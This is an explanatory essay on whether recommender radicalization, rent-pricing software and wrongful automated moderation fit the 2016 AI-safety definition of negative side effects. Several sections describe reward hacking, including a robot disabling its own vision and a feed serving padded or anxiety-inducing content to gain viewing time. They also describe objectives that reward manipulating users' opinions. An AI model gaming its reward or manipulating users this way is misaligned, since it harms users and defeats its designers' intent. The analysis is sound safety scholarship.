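# Recommender, Rent-Pricing and Content-Moderation Harms as Negative Side Effects of Narrow AI Objectives

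## The 2016 definition of a negative side effect

In AI safety research, a negative side effect is harm that an automated system does, while pursuing its objective, to something the objective leaves out. The stock example is a cleaning robot that breaks a vase because the vase is in its quickest path across the room. Some writers describe three harms from commercial software in the same terms: social-media feeds that draw some viewers toward extremist material, pricing programs that raise rents, and automated moderation that deletes posts which broke no rule. Whether these cases qualify depends on the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the one that later writers keep citing.

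### Objectives, proxies and incident databases

A machine-learning system learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its designers define success by choosing an objective function, a quantity for the system to maximize. For a video feed, this might be predicted viewing time. For a landlord's pricing program it might be rental revenue, and for a moderation system the rate at which its decisions match those of human reviewers. Engineers often express the same goal as an error to minimize. Optimization is the search for the settings that give the best value, and training does this by repeatedly making small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, in whichever direction improves the score.

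*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains that designers usually have to specify a simplified, measurable proxy for what they really want. Some proxies work well. Predicting the next word of a text, for example, has turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for answering a prompt sensibly. Others fail in ways that go unnoticed at first. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it built a tool that rated résumés by their similarity to those of past hires. After several months, engineers discovered that the tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's".

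When such systems hurt someone, the case may be recorded in an incident database, a public collection of reports on AI failures that researchers use to count and compare them. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed one such database when it held 92 incidents. They found some degree of malicious intent in 8 and inferred that, if the examples are representative, most AI incidents happen by accident. "Accident" there seems to cover everything without malice. The 2016 meaning is narrower, which matters when relabeling the entries, because a company can raise prices deliberately without malice, and that would not be an accident in the 2016 sense.

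People use "side effect" loosely too. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, counts political polarisation, addiction and fake news among the "side-effects" of recommender systems, which mostly optimize ad clicks and engagement because those are easy to measure. This is mainly a criticism of a bad proxy. A bad proxy can produce a side effect in the 2016 sense, but it can also produce other failures, and distinguishing them requires the fuller account.

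### Accidents and where they start

Amodei and colleagues broadly describe an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results". Elsewhere in the paper, they describe accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges when people specify the wrong objective function, train carelessly, or make other implementation errors.

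Amodei and colleagues also set aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy as worthy but separate subjects. Near the end, they list work on related problems, including abuse (people using machine learning to attack others) and the economic and social consequences of machine learning. Higher rents look much like an economic consequence, so at least one of the three cases is close to the boundary they set.

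"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes five problems that lead to accidents and sorts them by where in the process things went wrong. It illustrates each one with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| Where things go wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective function is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
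| The objective function is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| The designer can judge the results, but only at great cost | Scalable oversight | Treat a stray phone like a stray sweet wrapper, because nobody can check every item |
| The objective is right and the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right and the learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office |

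The grouping gives a usable test, which is whether the harm would remain if the system did its specified job perfectly. When the objective function itself is wrong, maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot with perfect information about the room still breaks the vase. Wrongful removals are harder to classify, because a moderation system that mistakes a permitted post for a forbidden one appears to have failed at its own objective, and better training data might fix the problem. That would put the harm in the bottom rows of the table, unless the objective makes such mistakes worthwhile.

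### The vase

In the fuller version of the example, the robot moves a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Amodei and colleagues write that if the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose the reward is 50 points for delivering the box, minus one point for each second taken. The straight route takes 10 seconds and earns 40 points. The route around the vase takes 12 seconds and earns 38. The formula doesn't include the vase, so the straight route earns 40 points whether or not the vase breaks, and a system that maximizes the reward takes that route. It gains nothing from breaking the vase itself, only from saving two seconds.

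Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". A system that optimizes it may then cause major disruption to gain "even a tiny advantage". This can happen without a malfunction or any intent to cause harm.

Subtracting points for breaking the vase protects only the vase. A robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and it may not be feasible to list a penalty for each. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that the designer should have formalized something closer to doing the task subject to common-sense constraints on the environment. The paper concedes that each omission could instead be treated as the particular designer's responsibility, but it prefers a general category because side effects resemble one another across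 very different tasks. Painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a remedy learned on one job might carry over to another. It is much less obvious that a change in a viewer's politics, a higher rent for a tenant and a deleted post resemble one another in this way.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the vase example into an experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. At DeepMind, they built small grids, like chessboards, in which a program moves one cell at a time. In the side-effects world, the program earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step, and a box stands in the way. If the program takes the short path, it pushes the box down into a spot where it can't be moved back. If it takes a longer path, it pushes the box to the right, which is reversible. The reward contains no term for the box. A second score, hidden from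 the program, also subtracted 5 points if the box ended up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ended up in a corner.

The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and reward, for a million steps each in this world and in eight others. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score in the worlds where it differed from the visible one. The researchers had expected this, since neither program had any way to infer an objective it could not observe. The result illustrates the vase example more than it reveals anything new. The toy case is also much easier than a real one, because the experimenters had written down exactly what the reward omitted.

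### Why side effects should be bad on average

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects "to be negative on average" because these effects tend to push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect human preferences, though some could be improvements. People have arranged the office more or less as they like it, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a related intuition into a formal model. It assumes that the world has far more value before anyone deploys an AI than after a highly capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, but one with superhuman ability that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world into something we would not recognize. The paper gives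 reasons to expect this gap in the settings it considers, but does not measure it in any real system. Pricing programs and feeds are also very different from that robot.

The argument from the status quo is strong for offices and vases. It is weaker where people disagree about whether the existing state was good, as they do about rents, public beliefs and which posts should stay up.

### What a case has to show

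Amodei and colleagues' text supports a checklist, though they never set one out. They state some items directly, and others come only from a close reading of the example.

1. Somebody specified an objective for the system. They state this: in their account the designer specifies a function that focuses on some particular task.
2. The objective has no term for some other feature of the world. They state this too; it is the core of the idea.
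3. The system harmed that feature by pursuing the objective. They state that an optimizing agent may disrupt its surroundings when this brings an advantage. That the harm must fall on the very thing the objective left out is an inference from the vase.
4. The designer did not want the harm. This follows from their definition of an accident, under which all five problems fall.
5. There is a baseline, a state or course of events against which the change counts as a change. This is an inference. Baselines come up in their discussion of remedies and play no part in the definition.

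The definition is hardest to apply where it depends on the designer's wishes. The paper uses "unintended", "unexpected" and "undesired", which do not mean the same thing. A harm can be foreseen and still count as a negative side effect, since Amodei and colleagues describe a designer who is "worried in advance about the vase" and adds a penalty for breaking it. Suppose instead that the designer foresees the breakage and could add the penalty, but decides not to because detours cost money. The designer has then deliberately left the vase out of the objective, and the 2016 text does not settle whether the breakage is an accident. A company that has heard complaints about its software for years is in roughly the same position as this designer.

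Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that this framing assumes a benevolent designer, whereas people who control a system can knowingly set priorities that harm others with less influence. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that led to a class action over the exposure of subscribers' private records. The example fits the 2016 definition poorly, because the company exposed the records while trying to build a better recommender, rather than the recommender exposing them while maximizing its objective. Raji and Dobbe would accept that description, but they argue that design and production choices also have side effects, including the labour of badly paid data annotators and the environmental cost of computing. On that reading, the concept covers far more of what technology companies do and no longer identifies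 a single mechanism.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) loosens the concept in another way, defining a negative side effect as any undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. The objective need not be at fault. For example, self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. Avoiding obstacles was the right aim, but the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward and startle the birds. Under the 2016 grouping, this looks like a failure of learning. The paper also allows for unavoidable side effects that users accept once they learn of them, so a side effect need not remain surprising.

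Amodei and colleagues discuss the choice of baseline when they consider penalizing a robot for changing its environment, the idea behind what are now called impact measures. If the baseline is the room's initial state, everything that happens counts as change, and the robot would resist the actions of other people and the ordinary course of events. A better baseline is what would have happened had the robot stood still, though suddenly stopping is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The commercial cases have the same problem. Rents rise in tight markets without any software, and people's politics shift for many reasons, so the harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which has to be estimated.

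### Recommendations and externalities

Two remarks in the 2016 paper bear directly on the commercial cases, and they pull in opposite directions.

The first comes in a passage on why accidents may become more important, which gives growing autonomy as one reason. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that simply output a recommendation to human users "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrast these with systems that control something directly, such as machines running an industrial process, where people cannot necessarily correct or oversee the damage. On a quick reading, two of the three cases seem to belong to the less harmful group, because a feed recommends videos to a viewer and a pricing program may recommend a rent to a property manager. Moderation software that deletes posts on its own would belong to the other group.

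The remark makes a weaker claim than that. Its only example is speech systems, and it is about how much harm is likely. Amodei and colleagues say in the same passage that safety problems can exist without the trends they describe, which only amplify the problems. The remark also doesn't account for scale. Being able to turn down a recommendation is a real safeguard when one person gets one suggestion. It protects less when a single system makes suggestions to millions of people, or when accepting a suggestion harms someone other than the person who accepts it.

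The second remark comes from their discussion of settings with several agents, including humans. They write that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". Economists use "negative externality" for a cost that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. They add that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Ideally, they want a system that understands everyone else involved and does not harm their interests, but they admit that practical versions are a long way off.

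This makes the concept easier to apply to feeds and rents, because disturbing the environment becomes a stand-in for hurting people, which is the concern in both cases. But it also raises the question of whose interests count. *Be Considerate* (2021), a reinforcement learning paper that quotes this remark, goes on to argue that an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another. A broken vase is a loss to nearly everyone in the office, whereas a higher rent is a loss to the tenant and income to the landlord, who is usually the customer the software was built for.

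### Side effects as a specification problem

Later researchers classed side effects as specification problems. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (whether human operators can analyse and understand the system) and specification (whether the system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions). Leike and colleagues distinguish robustness from specification formally, using R for the reward that the agent observes and R* for the score that captures what people actually want from it. They call a failure a robustness problem if R and R* are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Side effects fall into the second group, along with reward gaming, their name for reward hacking. They note that in real cases R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour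 the designer wishes for.

Researchers still use the 2016 vocabulary, but not consistently. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) treats *Concrete Problems* as the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem and also attributes side effects to a wrong objective function. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects side-effect avoidance to language models that operate software tools, whose risky actions researchers have mostly studied at the testing stage. Marklund and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the undesirable results of misspecified objectives in general, including side effects.

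Rudner and Toner apply the specification label to feeds. They separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy given to the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A platform trains its model to increase engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks and time on the site. Extremist content is highly engaging for some users, so the model learns to serve it to them. Rudner and Toner treat this as a gap between the design specification and the ideal one, which "would presumably be to maximize user engagement without radicalizing subsets of users".

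The classification depends on "presumably", which is a guess about what the platform wanted. Rudner and Toner later acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or "simply indifferent to potential harms". The 2016 account requires a designer who cares about the vase and an objective that gives it no weight. If the designer doesn't care about the vase either, the objective matches what he wanted, and the broken vase is not a failure of specification.

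## Side effects compared with reward hacking, externalities and intended harm

A single recommendation by a video feed can count as a side effect, a reward hack, harm used as a means or intended harm, depending on why it scored well on the feed's objective and what the operator wanted. The feed's output alone is not enough to determine either.

Suppose a feed ranks items by how many minutes a user will watch them. The user would watch item A for 5 minutes and benefit slightly (+1), or watch item B for 6 minutes and be seriously harmed (−10). The feed shows B because its objective function includes only watch time.

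### Four reasons for B to win

| Category | What the operator wanted | Why B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effect | Entertained users | B is more gripping, and it costs the user a night's sleep |
| Reward hacking | Useful instruction, with minutes as the measure of it | B is a padded tutorial that ends in bad advice |
| Harm as means | Entertained users | B makes the user anxious, and anxious users watch more tomorrow |
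| Intended harm | Minutes, whatever they cost the user | Any of the reasons above |

In the side-effect version, minutes measure entertainment fairly well and B is the more entertaining item, so the feed does the job the operator gave it. The harm is to the user's sleep, which the objective omits just as the robot's reward omitted the vase. No one thought to correct this, though a small change to the score would fix the choice. If the operator adds the user's benefit to the score, with a weight of w minutes per point, item A scores 5 + w and item B scores 6 − 10w, so A wins when w exceeds 1/11.

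In the reward-hacking version, the score goes up while the feed fails at its job. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a clever "easy" solution that formally maximizes the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Item B earns its extra minute through padding that teaches the user nothing. Showing B would still be a reward hack if it merely bored him, because minutes rose and usefulness didn't. The robot that breaks the vase causes a side effect because it still delivers the box, whereas the robot that disables its own vision is reward hacking because it cleans nothing.

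Harm can be a means only if the damage itself raises the score. Suppose the feed's score adds today's minutes and tomorrow's. After A, the user watches 5 minutes today and 5 tomorrow, for a total of 10. After B, he watches 6 today and, because he is anxious, 9 tomorrow, for a total of 15. If B were equally gripping but left him calm, the total would be 6 + 5 = 11, so 4 of the 5 minutes by which B beats A come from the harm. In the side-effect version, a B that did not disturb the user's sleep would still earn its 6 minutes, so removing the harm would not lower the feed's score.

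In the intended-harm version, the software may be identical to the software in any of the other three. The operator has read his company's research on lost sleep and knows he could add the weight w, but he leaves it out because he prefers the sixth minute. "Intended" is a loose word here, because he doesn't need the user to sleep badly, and many moral philosophers would say that he foresees the harm and accepts it. But he does intend the whole outcome, including the harm.

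A company's logs would look the same whether it never thought about users' sleep or decided to ignore it. The evidence that distinguishes the two cases is in memos, test results and the memories of people who attended the meetings.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, describes a case in between. She reads the 2016 problems as new versions of old difficulties with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good. When a designer did not reasonably foresee how a program would behave, she writes, there may be some sort of negligence. An operator who never checked how his feed affects people's sleep would fit that description, because he should have foreseen the harm.

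Roff also observes that a reward hack is a valid solution by the standards of a program that maximizes reward. It is a fault only by some outside standard, such as what the designer wanted. She compares this to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view that pushpin, a simple game, was worth as much as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. By the same logic, if an operator never cared whether tutorials were useful, the padded one's success is not a reward hack, and his feed is working.

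### Goodhart's law and the ad-placement loop

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates side effects mostly with robots. Its closest example to a recommender feed is a program that chooses which advertisements to display, and the paper discusses it under reward hacking.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several sources of reward hacking, including Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its example, a designer notices that a robot's success at cleaning normally goes along with how much bleach it uses. If he then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may use more than it needs or pour bleach down the drain, and bleach use no longer tracks cleaning. Minutes watched have the same weakness. People may well spend longer on videos they value, but a program rewarded for minutes watched also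 searches for anything else that keeps them watching.

The advertising example comes under a separate source of reward hacking, feedback loops. A program shows popular ads in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so the ads look more popular and their type gets larger still. An ad that had a brief burst of clicks can become permanently dominant. The designer meant clicks to show which ads were most useful, but the loop drowned out that information. Amodei and colleagues call this a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation breaks because part of the objective amplifies itself. A feed has the same structure if it shows B more often because B has gathered more minutes, since showing B more often gathers still more minutes.

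The 2016 paper's nearest precedent for a recommender lies outside its section on side effects, and it is not very close. Amodei and colleagues mention only "a temporary loss of revenue" from a broken ad loop, since testers can catch the fault or the company can replace the system. That loss falls on the operator, who relied on a misleading measure, whereas in the feed example the user is harmed and the operator may be doing very well.

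"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also includes some cases of reward hacking in which harm is a means to reward. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes in order to clean them. When a human is part of the process that produces the reward, a program may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward". The passage probably refers to a person who hands out the reward, but a viewer is in a similar position because his watching produces the score.

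Even the paper doesn't sharply separate side effects from reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues say that using easy-to-check approximations of an objective that takes a lot of effort to evaluate worsens both problems, because a careful assessment might have penalized the side effects and recognized the hacking. An operator who asked users a week later whether they were glad to have watched B would catch both the lost sleep and the useless tutorial. They also propose defending against reward hacking by building a program that maximizes reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour, which they say seems connected to avoiding side effects.

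A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), instead names "content recommenders which radicalize their users" as an example of negative side effects, alongside a robot that breaks equipment and future systems that transform the world for the worse. The example takes up one clause of the introduction, and the experiments use a game of coloured cells on a grid, not a recommender. The paper also refers to the side effects "of misspecification" just after describing a program that collected checkpoint rewards in a race instead of finishing it, which is a clear reward hack. The phrase seems to cover the consequences of wrong objectives generally, much as Marklund and colleagues use "reward hacking". Whether a recommender's harm is called a side effect or reward hacking therefore depends partly on the author, so classifying it requires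 looking at the mechanism that produced it.

### By-products and means

The worked example suggests a test for telling a by-product from a means. A harm is a means if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would lower the score, and otherwise it is a by-product.

If the vase in the earlier example were made of rubber, the robot would walk straight through, the vase would bounce, and the robot would still earn 40 points instead of the 38 it would get by going around. Breaking the vase gained the robot nothing, so the breakage is a by-product. But if the vase were bolted to the floor, the robot would have to take the longer route, so it did profit from the vase getting out of the way.

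Amodei and colleagues describe the vase example in two ways. In one passage the vase is simply in the robot's path. In another the robot knocks over the vase "because it can clean faster by doing so", which makes the knocking over sound useful in itself. Whether the harm is a means or a by-product depends on how finely one describes it. Knocking over the vase is a means of getting through, and breaking it is a by-product of knocking it over.

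Moral philosophers have argued for centuries about a similar distinction in the principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The principle can excuse a harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend as a means or an end. The good must also outweigh the harm, the circumstances must be serious enough to justify the harm, and the person must take care to keep it small. One extra minute of viewing is hardly a serious enough reason for a loss of 10, so proving that the lost sleep was only a by-product would do little to excuse the operator.

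The test is harder to apply to people than to vases, because a user comes back the next day and his condition affects how long he watches, whereas a broken vase has no further effect on the robot's score. Suppose that tired people watch more. The lost sleep, which did not raise the feed's score on Monday, then raises it on Tuesday, even though nobody has redesigned the feed. If the feed learns from its results and its objective covers several days, it may come to favour items like B for that reason, and the harm is then a means to a higher score. If tired people watch less, the harm remains a by-product and the operator loses some viewing time.

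*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) formalizes this. It finds that a feed that maximizes clicks has an incentive to control users' opinions only if the content it selects influences their opinions and the changed opinions influence clicks. The paper proposes rewarding the feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The feed then can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions.

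*Agent Incentives* (2021) generalizes the idea to what it calls an instrumental control incentive. The test is whether a variable lies on a path from the program's decision to its score in a diagram of which things cause which. For the robot, the path runs from the route through the time taken to the reward, and the condition of the vase is not on it. For the feed that counts two days, a path runs from the item through the user's state to tomorrow's minutes. The redesigned feed still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, so it would keep supplying content that people like.

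The test shows what an objective rewards. Whether a particular feed does what its objective rewards is a separate, empirical question, which also arises for the simulated recommenders in work such as *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Cutting the link may be harder than it looks because, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out, designers commonly build the model of the user from past data on what people clicked. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the predictions. On one plausible interpretation, such a feed is still influencing people in a goal-directed way.

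Even a successful redesign would leave some side effects in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) discusses "delicate states", which are easy to influence badly and for which it is hard to specify what we want. A person's political beliefs might be one. The paper's approach removes the program's incentive to control such a state, but the program may still influence it by accident. Safety then depends on the assumption that the state is stable, meaning that influence without a systematic incentive behind it does no great damage. This is plausible for a user who sees one odd video, but less obviously true for one who sees hundreds a week, all chosen for viewing time by a program with no incentive to change his beliefs.

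The distinction between harm as a by-product and harm as a means does hold for people, but telling the two apart takes evidence about what the harmed person does afterwards, not just about the harm itself. The answer can differ from one user to the next.

### Externalities

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. The textbook case is a factory whose soot dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner and his customers agree on a price, but the neighbours pay for the extra soap, so the owner produces more soot than he would if he had to pay for it himself.

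Calling a harm an externality identifies who is harmed, which the 2016 definition of a side effect doesn't do. The harm need not be accidental. A factory owner imposes the same externality whether he has never noticed the soot or has measured it carefully, so an operator who overlooked his users' sleep and one who knowingly accepted the harm to it fall into the same category. The concept leaves out the designer's intention and how the objective function went wrong. If the problem is an omission from the objective, somebody should improve the objective. If it is an externality, the usual remedies are taxes, liability or rules that make the decision-maker bear the cost, and these can work even on people who understand their objective perfectly well.

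Side effects and externalities are distinct concepts, and neither contains the other. A robot that breaks its owner's vase causes a side effect but no externality, at least if the owner chose to use the robot. Soot pollution is an externality even when no automated system is involved.

It is hard to say whether the feed's harm is an externality, because the user is both a party to the transaction and a person harmed. The −10 from item B can be split into a loss of 4 to the user and a loss of 6 to his family, who are affected by his staying up all night. The family's loss is an externality on any reading, since they never opened the app. Whether the user's loss is also an externality depends on which decision one considers. He decided to watch, so the loss from watching is his own, but he had no part in the operator's decision to rank B above A, and is an outsider to it. Economists who think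 he knew what he was choosing will prefer the first description, while those who doubt he could have known will lean to the second or call the problem one of information. Rents raise a further difficulty, because a tenant is a party to the lease and the extra rent is the landlord's income.

When Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, they shift the concern from what the designer wants to everyone's interests. Roff illustrates why this matters with a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people. A program that avoided only the effects its user dislikes would help him plan to do it. To refuse, she argues, it would need information about both his values and moral values, and a way to arbitrate between them. Treating the pinching as an externality at least counts the harm to the people he pinches, though it doesn't settle how much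 weight that harm gets.

### When omissions must end badly

None of these distinctions tells us how much damage an omission will do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, address that with a mathematical model of a human designer and a program that acts for him. It comes close to a formal version of the side-effect story, since it is about what happens to the things a designer cares about and leaves out. The assumptions are these:

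- The state of the world has L attributes that the human values, and more of any attribute is always better for him. His overall value is a function U.
- The attributes share a budget. A constraint, C ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what is left.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The program receives a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It improves the proxy step by step, and in the end gets as close as possible to the highest value the budget allows.

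By the first theorem, if the program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above the floor, the program could lower it a little and spend the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state couldn't have been final. This requires no hostility to the omitted attributes, because lowering them frees budget that can raise the proxy.

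This alone need not be a disaster, because the floor might be high enough to be acceptable. By the second theorem, however, optimizing any such proxy will end at or below any given level of value, however low, if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of value, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad. This happens mainly through diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue adds less value per unit of budget until the loss elsewhere exceeds the gain.

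Their illustration is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the user's limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes revenue and quality in the proxy and leaves out the other two.

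Suppose the feed begins with a chronological ranking that gives 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the program shifts attention toward the proxy, it reaches a point where all four are 5 and the total value is 20. The proxy can still rise, so the program continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. By then the total value has dropped to about 14.1.

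| State | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

During the first half of optimization, the proxy and the designer's true value rise together, so an operator who checked the results early would conclude that everything was going well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern of a gain, a plateau and a quick fall, and find that the true value eventually falls below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result in their own model, where a program with limited optimizing power can do better than doing nothing, even though a fully capable program with the same kind of objective would cause a catastrophe.

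The result in this example also depends heavily on the floors and the starting point. If the feed had begun with 10 for well-being and zero for everything else, optimizing the incomplete proxy would have raised the value to the designer from 10 to 14.1. The loss also can't grow without limit here, because the square of a negative number is positive, so driving well-being below zero would use up budget again. The more alarming theorem needs attributes that can fall a very long way while still freeing resources for the proxy.

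The model doesn't help distinguish harm that is a by-product from harm that is a means, because it treats an attribute's value and its use of the budget as one quantity. A fall in well-being therefore always frees something for revenue, whereas in the feed example B's effect on sleep might free nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do separate a wasteful program, which may destroy diversity for almost no gain, from an "efficient" one, which gives it up only in exchange for revenue or engagement. They prove that, for an efficient program, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of budget, so a designer who keeps revising the proxy can keep gaining as long as the program doesn't change the world faster than the designer can react. This guarantee ends when the top attributes, numbering one more than the proxy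 can hold, matter equally. In the table that happens at the midway state, where the value has reached its maximum of 20 and the designer should stop the program.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), questioned how widely its result applies. One wrote that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work", restated the theorems as fairly simple intuitions, and thought the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem. Another liked the paper for proving something the computer scientist Stuart Russell had stated informally, that a system which optimizes some variables will often push the rest to extremes. But this referee objected that the proposed solution requires designers to know which attributes matter most, and designers who know their true preferences that well could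 simply put them in the objective. A third doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences at all. The meta-review, which sums up the discussion, lists applicability to current real-world settings among the concerns.

The budget assumption seems the most doubtful for real platforms because it implies that well-being and revenue always compete at the margin. A feed that makes people miserable may drive them away, in which case neglecting well-being lowers revenue too. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens. It also applies to a fixed objective that is optimized to the end, while companies revise their rankings and stop well short of full optimization, so a platform could be anywhere on the path from 16 to 20 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call recommender systems perhaps the clearest demonstration of misaligned objectives, but they base that on other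 people's work and present no platform data. Marklund and colleagues say it remains unclear whether scenarios like theirs are easily avoidable.

The model also assumes that the designer values community well-being but leaves it out of the proxy. If the operator values only revenue and the quality of engagement, the proxy omits nothing they care about and the theorem no longer applies, even though the user who watched item B is just as tired.

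## How incident databases classify these cases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports on harm from AI, has had codes for causes since one of its earliest classification schemes, including one for side effects. But annotators did not give that code to the Christchurch attacker's entry, and they never applied the scheme to the other four entries that best match the three cases. One possible reason for reclassifying these cases as side effects, that incident databases record only outcomes, such as a radicalized viewer or a lost account, and omit how the system caused them, is therefore only partly true.

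### Five entries and their codes

According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the database opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its editors work mostly from press reports, writing a title and short description for each incident and naming the parties allegedly involved. Outside groups design classification schemes, which the database calls taxonomies, and annotators or a computer program apply them to some of the entries. An entry may have four schemes attached, or none.

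An outcome code labels the harm, and a mechanism code labels how the system caused it. Some schemes add an intent code for whether anyone meant or expected the harm.

Two of the five entries concern YouTube. Entry 89, *The Christchurch shooter and YouTube’s radicalization trap*, is about the man who killed 51 worshippers at two New Zealand mosques in March 2019. Entry 263, *YouTube Recommendations Implicated in Political Radicalization of User*, is about Caleb Cain, who told The New York Times how far-right videos had drawn him in. Entry 376, *RealPage Algorithm Allegedly Inflates Rents and Reduces Competition in Housing Market*, is about RealPage, whose YieldStar program suggests rents to landlords. The moderation cases are entry 1219, *Meta Platforms Users Report Being Wrongfully Locked Out*, and entry 1585, *Discord's Automated Moderation System Reportedly Wrongfully Banned More Than 8,000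 Users* (2026).

| Entry | What the editors describe | Outcome code | Mechanism code | Intent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89, Christchurch | A government report gave YouTube's recommendations an important role in the attacker's radicalization | Exposure to toxic content | Robustness, Assurance | Unintentional |
| 263, Cain | YouTube allegedly drove young men toward far-right ideologies | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Malicious actors and misuse | Unintentional |
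| 376, RealPage | Software allegedly let landlords coordinate rents by sharing private data | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | None | Intentional |
| 1219, Meta | Automated systems allegedly flagged innocent users for child exploitation content | None | Lack of capability or robustness | Unintentional |
| 1585, Discord | A bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans, according to Discord | None | None | None |

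"Robustness" and "Assurance" come from CSETv0, an early scheme by CSET. A program assigned every other code in the table, using a scheme by researchers at MIT. The MIT scheme places each incident in one of 23 subdomains, which are grouped into seven domains.

Sorting the MIT codes into columns took some interpretation because the subdomains include both outcomes, such as "exposure to toxic content", and mechanisms, such as "lack of capability or robustness". Each of the four entries with MIT codes has only one subdomain. If the program assigns an outcome, as it did for Christchurch, the MIT codes identify the cause only as an AI or a human.

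The program also classifies similar cases differently. Entry 476, *YouTube Recommendations Allegedly Promoted Radicalizing Material Contributing to Terrorist Acts*, covers the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris in 2015. It has the same subdomain as Cain's entry, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", while the Christchurch entry has "exposure to toxic content". All three entries involve allegations that YouTube's recommendations radicalized someone. A researcher who searched by subdomain for cases like Cain's would find the Gonzalez entry but miss the Christchurch one.

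The codes for Cain's case fit together badly. The program put it in the domain for malicious actors, but named an AI as the main cause and marked the harm as unintentional. Perhaps the malicious actors are the people who made the videos, and the unintentional part is how the feed spread them. That would be a reasonable account, but nothing in the codes confirms it.

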